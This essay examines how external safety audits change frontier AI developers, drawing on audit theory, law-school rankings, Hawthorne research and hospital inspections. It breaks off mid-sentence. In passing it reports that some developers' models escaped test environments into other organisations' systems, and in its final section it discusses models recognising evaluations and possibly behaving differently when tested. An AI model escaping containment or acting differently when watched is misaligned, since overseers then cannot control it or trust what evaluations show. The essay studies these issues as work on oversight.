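# How Safety Audits Change the AI Developers They Examine

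## What does it mean for an audit to change an AI developer?

A safety audit of an AI developer is an independent check of the company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that may not be public. The developers discussed here build "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are among the best known in the United States. Outsiders have long audited company accounts, food supply chains and consumer products. Audits of AI developers are more recent, and most of the American rules that call for them date from 2026.

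People usually audit a developer to find something out, but the audit can also change the developer. Staff learn that an auditor is coming, managers learn which documents will count, and someone looking for a missing record may discover a real fault and fix it. By the time the auditor writes a report, the developer may be working differently than it would have without the audit. This can be a nuisance, a deception or the purpose of the audit, depending on what changed and for how long.

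### What an auditor examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides auditing into verification and evaluation. In verification, the auditor checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true. In evaluation, the auditor judges the developer's systems and practices against a standard, such as a regulation, the industry's best practice or the company's own policy. Both require deep access to information that the company does not publish.

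An auditor can verify a developer's claim without evaluating the practice it describes. Suppose a developer has stated that it tests every model, before release, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor who finds test results dated before the releases has verified the claim. But the tests may be too weak to detect a dangerous model, and only an evaluation of the tests would reveal that. AI researchers also use "evaluation" in a narrower sense, to mean a set of tasks they run on a model to measure what it can do or how it tends to behave. An auditor may use such tests as evidence, but they are not an audit, because they don't examine the company.

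Brundage and colleagues argue that this omission matters because risk arises from how software, computing hardware and governance interact. A model that does well in every test can still do harm if a thief copies it, or if the developer uses it internally before the safety staff have looked at it. They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, breaches of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would therefore examine the model's internals and training process, the allocation of computing power, security practices, the AI systems that staff use internally, and records of how managers reached safety decisions. They would also interview the people involved.

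Examination changes some of this material but not all of it. An untouched server log from last March stays the same whether or not an auditor is due. A finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, also stay the same, although the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness). People are more changeable, and a review meeting goes differently when an auditor is in the building.

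### One developer, three responses

The psychologist Donald Campbell described the general problem in a 1957 article on experiments in social settings. He called a measurement reactive if it changes the phenomenon under study. For example, he worried that pretests could have this effect. People who fill in a questionnaire about their attitudes before an experiment may respond differently to the experiment because the questionnaire set them thinking. The term covers any change that a measurement causes in what it measures, whether good or bad.

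Suppose a developer must show an auditor that it carries out its release reviews. Company policy requires three people from outside the product team to read the test results before any model is released, write down their objections, and sign a form once the product team has dealt with them. The audit should establish whether competent people with the power to stop a release really weighed the evidence. The auditor can seldom see that directly, so he or she looks for a proxy, a measurable sign that stands in for it. In this case, the proxy is a signed and dated form for each release.

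Reviewers who used to skim the results may read them carefully while the auditor is around, then go back to skimming. This is an observation effect, a change that happens because people know they are being watched and that fades when the observer leaves.

The company may instead improve its forms without changing its reviews, which is gaming. For example, someone fills in the missing forms and reminds reviewers that an empty objections box looks bad. Gaming need not involve lying. A company could relabel its smaller releases as "updates", which the policy does not cover, and get a perfect score.

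During a search for missing forms, managers may learn that reviewers receive the test results only an hour before they have to sign, and give them a week instead. If reviewers are still reading the results properly long after the auditor has left, the audit has produced reform.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the developer makes ten releases a year. Without any audit, it would give five of them a real review, both this year and next. The auditor counts nine such reviews.

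| Response | Unaudited practice | Practice during the audit | What the auditor records | Practice a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation effect | 5 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Gaming | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Reform | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The first three columns of numbers are different quantities, and a good deal of muddle comes from treating them as one. Unaudited practice is what the developer would have done had there been no audit. Practice during the audit is what staff do while the auditor is at work. The auditor's record is a measurement of that practice, with whatever errors the proxy lets in. The distance between the record and unaudited practice splits into two parts:

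recorded result − unaudited practice = (recorded result − practice during the audit) + (practice during the audit − unaudited practice)

The first bracket is error in the record, and the second is change in the company. The whole gap of four reviews falls in the first bracket in the gaming row and in the second bracket in the other two rows. Nothing in the auditor's file distinguishes those two rows, so telling them apart takes a later look.

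Real cases are messier than the table. A record can be inaccurate even when nobody is gaming the audit, and it can make practice look better or worse than it is. For example, a team that argues hard over every release but forgets the forms will score below its practice. Gaming can also make practice worse, if staff spend hours on paperwork that they would have spent reading test results. One company can show all three responses at once, in different departments or in the same one.

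The number in the first column is the hardest to obtain because it describes what the developer would have done without the audit, which an auditor can estimate but not observe. Practice before the audit is an unreliable substitute, since the developer might have tightened its reviews that year anyway, after a frightening incident or because a rival did.

### A true picture or a better company

An auditor who wants an accurate picture of the release reviews should disturb them as little as possible. They would ask for forms and messages from before anyone mentioned an audit, choose the releases to check without warning, keep quiet about which signs count, and withhold advice until the work was over. An auditor who wants better reviews would do nearly the opposite: publish the criteria early, announce the visit, tell the reviewers what they are getting wrong, and come back to see whether they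 have stopped. If a developer improves its practices the week before the visit, it spoils the evidence for the first auditor but helps the second, provided the changes reach the reviews themselves and last.

A client should ask for different things depending on what it wants to know. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, expects business customers, insurers and investors to press for audits, according to Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. An insurer that writes a policy for next year cares about next year's reviews. Reform during the audit doesn't harm that insurer, but an observation effect would lead it to charge too little. A regulator who asks whether the company properly reviewed the model it released last March needs to know how the reviews ran then,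 so later reform is irrelevant.

Ordinary audit procedure can make the record more accurate but less complete. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies get a structured opportunity to correct factual errors before the auditor concludes. This is fair, and it improves the record when the auditor has misread something. But a developer that sees a draft finding can also hurriedly fix the fault and ask the auditor to drop the finding. If the auditor agrees, readers get an accurate account of the company after the fix but never learn that the fault existed.

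### Who audits AI developers in December 2026

At the start of 2026, outside checks depended largely on the developers' goodwill. Brundage told Kahn that nobody forced the companies to work with outside experts and that they more or less wrote their own rules. He was then launching the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes auditing and works on standards for it but does not conduct audits. Most outside assessors worked from public information and public products. Those with more access usually had it through individual contracts, and the developer had a large say in the timing, the scope and what the assessor could publish. Specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, do much of this work. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside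 the company with access close to that of its own staff.

The European Union's AI Act does not explicitly call for audits of how AI companies test their models, Kahn notes, but the code of practice that accompanies it asks developers of models with "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. The code therefore covers outside evaluation of models but not outside examination of release reviews.

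American states have gone further, though unevenly. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. The act does not require developers to hire an auditor, and neither does New York's similar frontier AI law, the RAISE Act.

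Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo an outside audit of their safety practices every year, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). The act also sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, and it requires developers to publish a safety framework and update it annually. An auditor in Illinois will therefore be able to check the developer against a framework the developer wrote.

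California has meanwhile begun to regulate the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two measures from 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for auditing bodies. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. California is thus deciding who may audit developers, but it does not yet require audits. Virginia, another of the three states, has asked a legislative commission to study licences for auditors.

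At the federal level the footing is a promise. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on frontier AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which develops models of its own, did not sign. Several signatories had by then disclosed that their models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The text asks each company for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

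- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them

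The division of labour is sensible. The auditor reports on the controls and the company's team and board must repair them, so the auditor need not choose between observing the controls and improving them. However, the phrase "auditor or evaluator" is broader than it looks, and might well cover a firm that tested a model but never looked at the release reviews.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. In New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, but he also thought firms could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation grow louder. Elon Musk of xAI said the executives had essentially agreed to grade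 each other's homework. His description is harsh on the external auditors, but it fits another clause of the accord, under which the companies meet regularly to set the standards themselves.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors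 to 'monitor model safety'*.

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. An auditor who started immediately could check the developer against its existing policies and perhaps little else. Examining release reviews before the new standards arrive would still provide a rough baseline for measuring what the audits change. That baseline would not show unaudited practice, because the six companies have known since September that auditors were coming. They had also already adopted or promised some of the accord's measures, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). If their release reviews are better in 2027 than in the summer of 2026, the auditors may be the reason, but so may those earlier promises or the alarm over the escaped models.

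## How does being measured change an organisation?

The most detailed account of how outside measurement changes an organisation comes from American law schools. In 1990 the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* extended its university rankings to graduate schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder later asked people in law schools how the rankings had affected their work. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) presents their main argument, and their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on observation and more than 200 interviews with law students, deans and other administrators.

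The magazine compares law schools with one another, using surveys and statistics that come largely from the schools, whereas an auditor examines one organisation from the inside. But both produce an outsider's verdict that other people may act on, and the rankings' effect on law schools depended on whether people did. Espeland (2016), in *Reverse Engineering and Emotional Attachments as Mechanisms Mediating the Effects of Quantification*, recalls that a few deans denounced the first rankings and most schools ignored them. Administrators took them seriously only once they realised that prospective students were using them.

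The interviews are good evidence of how people inside the schools understood the changes, but weaker evidence of what caused them. Espeland and Sauder had no comparison group of similar, unranked law schools. Many of the people they interviewed also hated the rankings and may have blamed them for too much. One administrator thought the dean's job had changed dramatically in ten or fifteen years, but that rankings were only a small part of the reason. Still, some of the changes are hard to explain without the rankings. For example, schools began courting students who wanted to transfer in their second year because the magazine counted only first-year students' test scores.

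### How a ranking can come true

The sociologist Robert Merton used "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Espeland and Sauder argue that rankings work like this. Suppose two law schools are equally good, but chance differences in the data put one 30th and the other 35th. Applicants with high test scores choose the school in 30th place. Some law firms use the rankings when they hire, so that school's graduates find jobs more easily, and some universities use them to decide which departments get money. A year later, the school in 30th place is really ahead of the other, with better students, better job figures and more to spend, all of which count towards the next ranking.

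The magazine's survey of reputations creates another feedback loop. Academics and lawyers have to rate many schools they know little about, and Espeland and Sauder argue that these raters rely on what they remember of earlier rankings, so a school's past rank influences its reputation score.

Among AI developers, a chance difference in audit ratings could lead to a real difference in safety. Suppose auditors rate two companies' safety practices, and one scores slightly higher by luck. Insurers offer it better terms, cautious customers move to it, and safety researchers prefer to work there. It can then afford more thorough release reviews than its rival, and the next auditors find a real gap. None of this would happen if the reports stayed confidential, or if they differed so much in scope that nobody could compare the companies.

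### Many qualities, one number

Espeland and Sauder's other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on a common scale. The law school ranking did this with four indicators, which Espeland sets out with their weights:

| Indicator | Weight | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 40% | Surveys of law faculty and of practitioners |
| Selectivity | 25% | First-year students' earlier grades and admission test scores; share of applicants admitted |
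| Placement | 20% | Employment at graduation and nine months later; pass rate in the bar exam |
| Faculty resources | 15% | Spending per student, student–faculty ratio, volumes in the library |

The magazine standardises the results, so that they are all in comparable units, then weights them, adds them up and rescales the total so that the top school gets 100. Leaving out the rescaling, and treating each indicator as a single standardised figure, the sum is:

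score = 0.40 × reputation + 0.25 × selectivity + 0.20 × placement + 0.15 × resources

The formula sets how large a gain in one quality makes up for a loss in another, though nobody had previously traded these qualities against each other. A school that raises its resources by one unit gains 0.15 points, which offsets a fall of 0.375 units in its reputation. Nobody has to argue that more library books really compensate for a worse reputation among lawyers, because the formula already treats them as if they do. It gives no weight to the quality of teaching or the goals of particular schools.

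A single scale also makes it harder for organisations to deceive themselves. One administrator told Espeland and Sauder that fifty schools in any discipline think they are in the top twenty, and that before the rankings they could easily keep thinking so. Within a school, the rankings let a dean compare the admissions office with the careers office by what each contributed to the rank, although the two do quite different work.

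An AI developer's auditor might examine its release reviews, its defences against theft of model weights and its monitoring of internal AI systems. An auditor who reports on each separately does little to put them on a common scale. If the auditor combines them into one grade, as some published scorecards of AI companies do, managers will probably look for the easiest points to gain. A company might put up with weak release reviews because a security purchase would raise its grade as much as better reviews would. This is an inference from how a combined grade is calculated, as well as from the law schools.

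### What changed in the law schools

The rankings affected the schools' budgets. At one school, students told the dean they saw no reason why their job prospects should suffer, and the dean invested in areas likely to earn the school points. Administrators talked openly of "buying" high test scores with scholarships. Another dean, new to the post, had a question about accounting rather than spending, and asked the member of staff who filled in the annual return whether the instructional budget included the endowment money that paid for a visiting professor.

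The rankings also changed people's jobs. Espeland and Sauder found careers staff at law schools chasing graduates for employment data when they might have been advising students. Many schools came to rely on research departments, their own or the wider university's, to produce the statistics and occasionally massage them. When a school slipped a few places, the dean had to write to alumni, answer the board and hold a meeting to calm the students, often about a change the dean considered statistical noise.

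In admissions, schools worked out targets for grades and test scores and devised formulas for reaching them. They encouraged applications from people they would later reject, which made the schools look more selective. Espeland notes that schools pushed aside the question of whether they were admitting the best students.

These changes fall between gaming and reform. When a law school gives a scholarship to an applicant with a high test score, it gains a student who really has that score. Whether this improves legal education depends on whether the test predicts who will be a good lawyer, and on how the school would otherwise have spent the money.

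### Working backwards from the result

Espeland's later article describes two mechanisms that explain in more detail how people in the schools responded, one of which she calls reverse engineering. Staff break the ranking into its components, decide which ones they can most easily change, and work backwards from the number they want to the routines that would produce it. This requires detailed records, forecasts of next year's rank and as much information as possible about the magazine's methods, so schools read the published methodology, followed the magazine on social media and traded tips with trusted friends. The dean of a school that had dropped out of the top fifty said they had studied the method to learn "what counts the most and what is perhaps the most manipulable", and added that these were not necessarily the same.

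Outside experts can be part of the process. Espeland's example is the Manville Corporation, an asbestos company facing thousands of lawsuits from people with cancer. In 1981 its accounting firm acknowledged the litigation in a footnote but called the liability impossible to calculate. The next year a new chief executive and a new accounting firm calculated it, with the caveat that the estimate might be half or double the true figure. With that number Manville could file for bankruptcy and avoid much of the liability. The case may be relevant to auditors of AI developers because Manville got the figure it needed from professionals who were supposed to be independent of it.

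Reverse engineering need not be dishonest. A developer that works backwards from "reviewers must have time to read the test results" will probably give them more time. Espeland expects manipulation where the stakes are high, the results are public, the goal is hard to reach or the measure is a poor proxy for the goal. She expects more real effort where people regard the measure as legitimate, have time to carry out new policies, and get credit for trying as well as for succeeding. She drew these judgements from her cases and did not test them against each other. The point about time applies directly to annual audits, because a year is long enough for a school to change how it fills in a survey but too short for it to change its reputation.

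An AI developer would therefore probably keep a spreadsheet listing the auditor's criteria, the likely finding on each, the cost of improving it and the person responsible. It would probably also hold a rehearsal audit some weeks before the real one, perhaps run by a former auditor on its staff. All of this is inference, and none of these preparations would show whether the company was gaming the audit. To judge that, one would look at which improvements the company funded.

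### Caring about the result

The other mechanism, emotional attachment, involves less calculation. Espeland found anxiety at every level, from students to deans. When one school rises in the ranking, another falls, small differences in score can move a school several places, and the results for every school come out on the same day. Good news brought little relief, and one dean expected about five minutes of excitement before the worrying began again. People were angry that journalists with no training in education had such power over them, and some were ashamed of how much attention they paid to the rankings anyway.

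People who despise a measure can still be drawn into it by trying to beat it. The new dean who asked about the visiting professor's salary had never before thought about the budget in terms of the rankings, and on noticing the change said, "Oh God, I'm getting the disease". Trying to outwit the magazine made administrators feel in control, but it also made them care about winning.

Reverse engineering and emotion can reinforce each other. Anxious staff take the score apart to see what they can do about it, and may then see it only as a number to move. Staff who are already cynical may think it fair to manipulate a measure they consider worthless. Espeland, however, thinks emotions mattered less in particular decisions than in how people made sense of what was happening to them.

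How an audit changes a developer presumably depends a good deal on what its engineers think of the auditor. A critical finding might embarrass them into fixing the fault if they respect the auditor's technical judgement. If they think the auditor is just ticking boxes, they will probably provide only what the checklist requires. Feelings would probably be strongest where several companies' results appear together, because staff would treat the results as a ranking even if the auditors never ranked anyone.

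### Made to be audited

An organisation that expects auditors can rearrange itself so that there is something to audit. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued this in *The Audit Society* (1997) about Britain, where checking had spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. He held that before auditors can inspect performance, managers have to express it in a form that an auditor can check, through control systems, written procedures and records.

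Two things can then go wrong. In decoupling, the organisation keeps its formal policies for show while daily work goes on as before. It may set up a special office to deal with the auditors and keep them away from other staff. In colonisation, the audit's values come to dominate the work, and staff start to believe that what matters is what an auditor can check. Power treated these as extremes, with most organisations somewhere in between.

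*Audit Culture Revisited* (Shore and Wright, 2015) describes a case at the Ford Motor Company that comes close to colonisation, though the measuring was internal. In the 1940s Ford hired ten statistical experts from the US army air force, including Robert McNamara, later the company's president. Each section's manager had targets, and a higher level of the bureaucracy measured performance against them. Sections competed, managers gamed the system, and one manager admitted that supervisors cared only about meeting output targets, even if that meant subverting Ford's quality controls. Shore and Wright are severe critics of what they call audit culture, and they choose examples that support their criticism. Ford still illustrates how a measure can crowd out its purpose without any outside scrutiny.

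Power (2024) acknowledges in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* that his book didn't explain how the effects of auditing persist and change, as critics had complained. His answer is a model he had already set out in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019), which attributes much of the effect to the audit trail, the chain of records that lets someone trace a reported result back to what happened. In this model, people who repeatedly produce such records gradually come to take them for the facts of performance, even when they know how much the records leave out. They also acquire a habit of record-making, which they carry into areas where nobody has asked for it. The 2019 paper builds this theory from earlier research but doesn't test it.

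Power is less gloomy about measurement than many of his readers. People easily neglect things they value but never record, and accounting can make those things visible and give managers something to act on. Power cites the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood, who remarked that the cost of patient care was only an idea of health economists until accountants made it operational. A record can therefore both distort a value and protect it, and Power would weigh the two effects case by case.

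We can again only infer what each possibility might look like in an AI developer's release reviews. Under decoupling, a compliance team writes up the reviews for the auditor while the reviewers keep skimming. Under colonisation, the reviewers take the process seriously but begin to raise only the objections they can document and close. They write "The model failed test 14" on the form but leave out "I don't understand why it did that". On the favourable reading, a worry that used to be mentioned in a hallway and then forgotten is now recorded with a number, an owner and a date, and a product manager who wants to ship the model has to answer it in writing.

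### Ceremony or real change

Power took the idea of decoupling from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). The paper starts from the fact that organisations need others to regard them as legitimate. They therefore adopt the structures that modern societies expect of a proper organisation, such as a personnel department or a planning process, whether or not these help with the work. The paper calls these structures "myths" because they express a widely shared belief about rational organisation. They bring in support and resources. The paper argues that, because they may also get in the way of the job, organisations decouple them from daily work.

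Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations can maintain a gap between their policies and their work, which they call decoupling, by avoiding inspection and evaluation that might expose it and relying on everyone's good faith. Under these conditions, a developer could publish an admirable safety policy and change nothing else. An audit makes that harder, at least if the auditor examines the work as well as the policy.

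*The Discipline of Rankings* (Sauder and Espeland, 2009) found that law schools could not keep a magazine's rankings from affecting budgets, jobs and admissions, even when administrators thought the rankings absurd. On Meyer and Rowan's account, one might have expected the schools to put up a front for the magazine and protect the classroom behind it. Sauder and Espeland explain why this didn't happen with two ideas from the philosopher Michel Foucault. Under surveillance, people who know that others can check on them at any time start to police themselves. Normalisation means judging everyone against one standard, so a school with different aims just looks worse. The pressure therefore came partly from the staff themselves, who had internalised the ranking.

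The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Meyer and Rowan describe structures that outsiders accept on trust, whereas the law schools faced a number that outsiders looked up every year. The schools bound themselves tightly to that measure, but it was only loosely connected to what it stood for, which left room for some decoupling. Espeland reports that some schools hired their unemployed graduates until the date for counting jobs had passed, which improved the placement figures but not the graduates' prospects.

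An AI developer can probably decouple an audit from its work most easily when the auditor visits once a year, by appointment, and deals mostly with the compliance team. Decoupling is probably hardest when the auditor can talk to reviewers and follow a decision through internal messages. If this inference is right, the audits that are hardest to decouple are also the most likely to colonise the work, which buyers of audits may not like.

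### When several outsiders are measuring

The law schools had one dominant ranker, but many organisations have several, whose criteria may conflict, and they cannot conform to all of them. Pollock, D'Adderio and colleagues (2018) studied this situation in *Conforming or transforming?*, using ethnography (close observation of people at work) at several sites. They found that organisations had more choice than earlier research suggested. Some decided which rankings to respond to, learned how rankers work, and formed connections with them. These organisations could then shape their own positions and had some influence over the criteria. Pollock and colleagues call this "reflexive transformation", in contrast to "reactive conformance", where an organisation simply adjusts itself to the measure.

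Their finding limits what one can infer from law schools, although it does not show how common such influence is. Large AI developers look more like the organisations in this study. The same company may face the annual audit in Illinois, the external auditor it promised under the September accord, and the evaluators in the European code of practice. It would probably put most effort into whichever of these its customers and regulators read, set up a full-time team to deal with assessors, and seek a place on the groups that write the standards. The last prediction needs little inference, because the companies already meet under the accord to set standards themselves. A developer that helps to write the criteria can bring them closer to what it already does, and so get a better result the next year without improving its release reviews or even touching up its forms.

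## How much does observation alone change behaviour?

People sometimes behave differently when someone is watching. The best-known evidence comes from the Hawthorne Works, a telephone factory near Chicago that gave the "Hawthorne effect" its name, but the data don't support the story textbooks tell about it. In that story, researchers in the 1920s turned up the lights in a workshop and the women there worked faster. The researchers then dimmed the lights and the women worked faster still, supposedly because they were responding to the attention rather than the light. Hospitals have since produced better evidence of how much observation changes behaviour and for how long.

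### The lighting experiments at Hawthorne

In 1924 the US National Research Council began experiments at Western Electric's Hawthorne telephone equipment factory to find out whether better lighting raised output. The workers were women in three departments who mainly assembled relays and wound coils of wire. During the first winter the researchers varied the artificial light in all three departments. From February 1926 they varied it in only one room, but kept recording output in the other two until the end of the summer. Finally they moved the workers from that room into a space with blacked-out windows and gradually dimmed the lamps.

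Nobody analysed the results properly at the time, and later scholars thought the data were lost. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, traced the data to archives in Milwaukee and Boston and concluded that the famous pattern was "entirely fictional". Output did jump on days when the lighting changed, but those days were all Mondays, because staff altered the lamps on Sundays, when the factory was closed. Output rose just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because it was always very low on Saturdays.

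The first year's figures, taken alone, are consistent with an effect of observation. Output rose to about 10% above its starting level during the experiments and fell back after they stopped in April. In the second round, output in the experimental room peaked at around 20% above the starting level, but it also rose in the two rooms that had left the experiment. When the researchers paused for the summer, output fell in all three rooms, as it had the summer before, so the decline was probably seasonal.

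The experiments may still have had a small effect. After adjusting for the amount of light, the weather, the day of the week and the general trend, Levitt and List found output 3–4% higher during the experiments than before them. That difference disappeared in a stricter comparison of days within the same room and month, so output did not change abruptly when an experiment started or stopped. They could not tell whether the experiments raised output gradually or output in that one room was rising for some other reason.

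A clearer result would not have shown how much observation alone changes behaviour either. The researchers recorded output in all three rooms, so comparing the rooms shows the effect of taking part in an experiment, but not of having one's work counted. The workers also heard about each lighting change as it began, and some had to move to another room.

### Nineteen attempts to measure the effect

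McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, looked for studies designed to detect whether taking part in research changes what people do. They found 19, all but one in the health sciences, and 12 of these reported a statistically significant effect. They left out reanalyses of the Hawthorne data, partly because managers had changed other things during the original experiments.

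Fourteen of the studies had yes-or-no outcomes, and their combined odds ratio was 1.17. This means that if half of a group would do something when nobody was studying them, about 54% would do it as participants in a study. In the studies where people were observed or knew that someone was studying them, the ratio was 1.21, or about 55%. In the randomised trials it was only 1.06, which is compatible with no effect.

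These averages are little help in predicting what will happen in a new setting. The studies ranged from interviewing people before an election to watching clinicians at work, and their results also varied widely. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect and that any effect depends heavily on the task and the context. Only two studies found changes lasting more than six months. In both, researchers questioned participants repeatedly and relied on their reports of their own behaviour.

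The usual explanation is that people guess what the researchers hope to see and conform to it. That fits many of the positive results, but also many of the negative ones. Another possibility, which worried Donald Campbell, is that the questions themselves prompt people to think. This effect would come from the questions rather than from being watched, and it could easily outlast the study.

The term "Hawthorne effect" is also a convenient label for puzzling results. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, describe their own trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose in both arms, although public health data indicated a decrease, and they wondered whether the trial itself had caused the rise.

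### Washing hands in front of an auditor

Many hospitals check hand hygiene by sending an auditor to a ward to count how often staff clean their hands. Electronic dispensers can keep counting when the auditor is away, which makes it possible to measure how much the auditor's presence changes behaviour.

In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley and colleagues (2014) used a system that logged every use of soap and alcohol rub on two units of a teaching hospital for eight months. It also tracked the auditors' movements.

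| Dispensers compared | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| One to five minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| Out of sight, at the same time | 1.48 |
| The same dispensers during the week before | 1.07 |

The most informative comparison is with the rate a few minutes before the auditor arrived. Auditors may well choose busy times for their visits, but a ward is unlikely to become two and a half times busier in those few minutes. Dispenser use rose in the hallways but did not change significantly inside patients' rooms. The researchers counted how often people used the dispensers, not how often they needed to, so some of the extra washing may have been for show.

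The effect also fades quickly. *Out of sight, out of mind*, by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, followed two transplant wards from May 2018 to January 2019, where auditors stood openly in random places for an hour at a time. Hand hygiene rose about two and a half times in the room nearest the auditor and less elsewhere on the ward. The increase lasted no more than an hour after the auditor left.

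These studies compare handwashing rates in the same hospital with and without an auditor present. This makes them good at detecting a short-lived response to the auditor, but they would miss any lasting effect of being audited. If years of auditing had taught everyone to wash their hands more often, both rates would be higher and the difference between them might be the same.

A study in a São Paulo intensive care unit comes close to giving all three of the quantities that an audit can confuse. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that human observers recorded staff cleaning their hands on 64.7% of the occasions that required it. An electronic system running at the same time put the figure at 70.6%. With no human observer present, an enhanced version of the system measured 40.3%. If we take the electronic figures as the actual practice, the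 gap between the auditor's record and practice without an observer is:

64.7 − 40.3 = (64.7 − 70.6) + (70.6 − 40.3) = −5.9 + 30.3 = 24.4 percentage points

The observers slightly understated what staff did in front of them, but that behaviour was quite unrepresentative of what staff usually did. Observation may not explain the entire 30-point difference, because the enhanced system ran day and night and staff may behave differently at night.

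### Fewer deaths during inspections

Hand hygiene matters because it protects patients, but a hospital could improve it for an hour without helping any of them. In a 2017 study that Miller describes in *Under Scrutiny*, Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and colleagues at Harvard looked at deaths instead. They studied inspections by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Its inspectors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation or even close.

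The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. The researchers compared about 245,000 patients admitted during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before or after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of the patients admitted during inspection weeks had died, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one death per 800 admissions. In major teaching hospitals the adjusted gap was larger, at 0.38 points.

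Because hospitals don't choose the week of their inspection, these comparisons are more convincing than most before-and-after comparisons. The two groups of patients were similar, and the number of admissions did not change noticeably. When the researchers randomly reassigned the inspection dates a thousand times, the real drop in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the drops they got by chance. The benefit faded soon after the inspectors left, so it looks like an effect of being observed.

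It is much less clear what the staff did differently. Better hand washing might have reduced hospital-acquired infections, but infection rates were no lower in inspection weeks, and most other safety measures were also unchanged. The researchers suggest that doctors were more vigilant in general, but senior doctors spending more time on the wards would explain the result equally well. The surrounding weeks are also an imperfect guide to how staff work without inspections, because staff who expect inspectors at some point in the year may already be more careful.

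Release reviews at an AI developer are harder to observe than hand washing. Anyone in the corridor can see someone clean their hands, which takes seconds, but a reviewer may need several hours alone at a desk to read test results properly. An auditor who sits in on the review meeting would probably hear better questions than usual, but might have little effect on how carefully people read beforehand. The hospital findings also suggest that an auditor should not infer much about outcomes from improved conduct. Hand hygiene near an auditor more than doubled, while the death rate during inspections fell by less than 2%.

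### When the model recognises a test

An auditor of an AI developer may also test a model, and the model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested. A tidy, invented scenario that tempts the model to misbehave doesn't look much like ordinary work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved as its developer intended. The model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

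That figure measures recognition, or at least suspicion, of a test, not a change in behaviour. A driver can suspect that there is a speed camera round the corner without slowing down. The blogger cheema (2026) makes this distinction in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique of Anthropic's report on the model. Using tools that read the model's internal states, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts. But cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

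Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the missing quantity. Take some property of a model's behaviour, such as how often it deceives its user. Measure it on the same tasks in two sets of contexts, one that looks like a test and one that resembles ordinary use. The evaluation differential (ED) is the difference:

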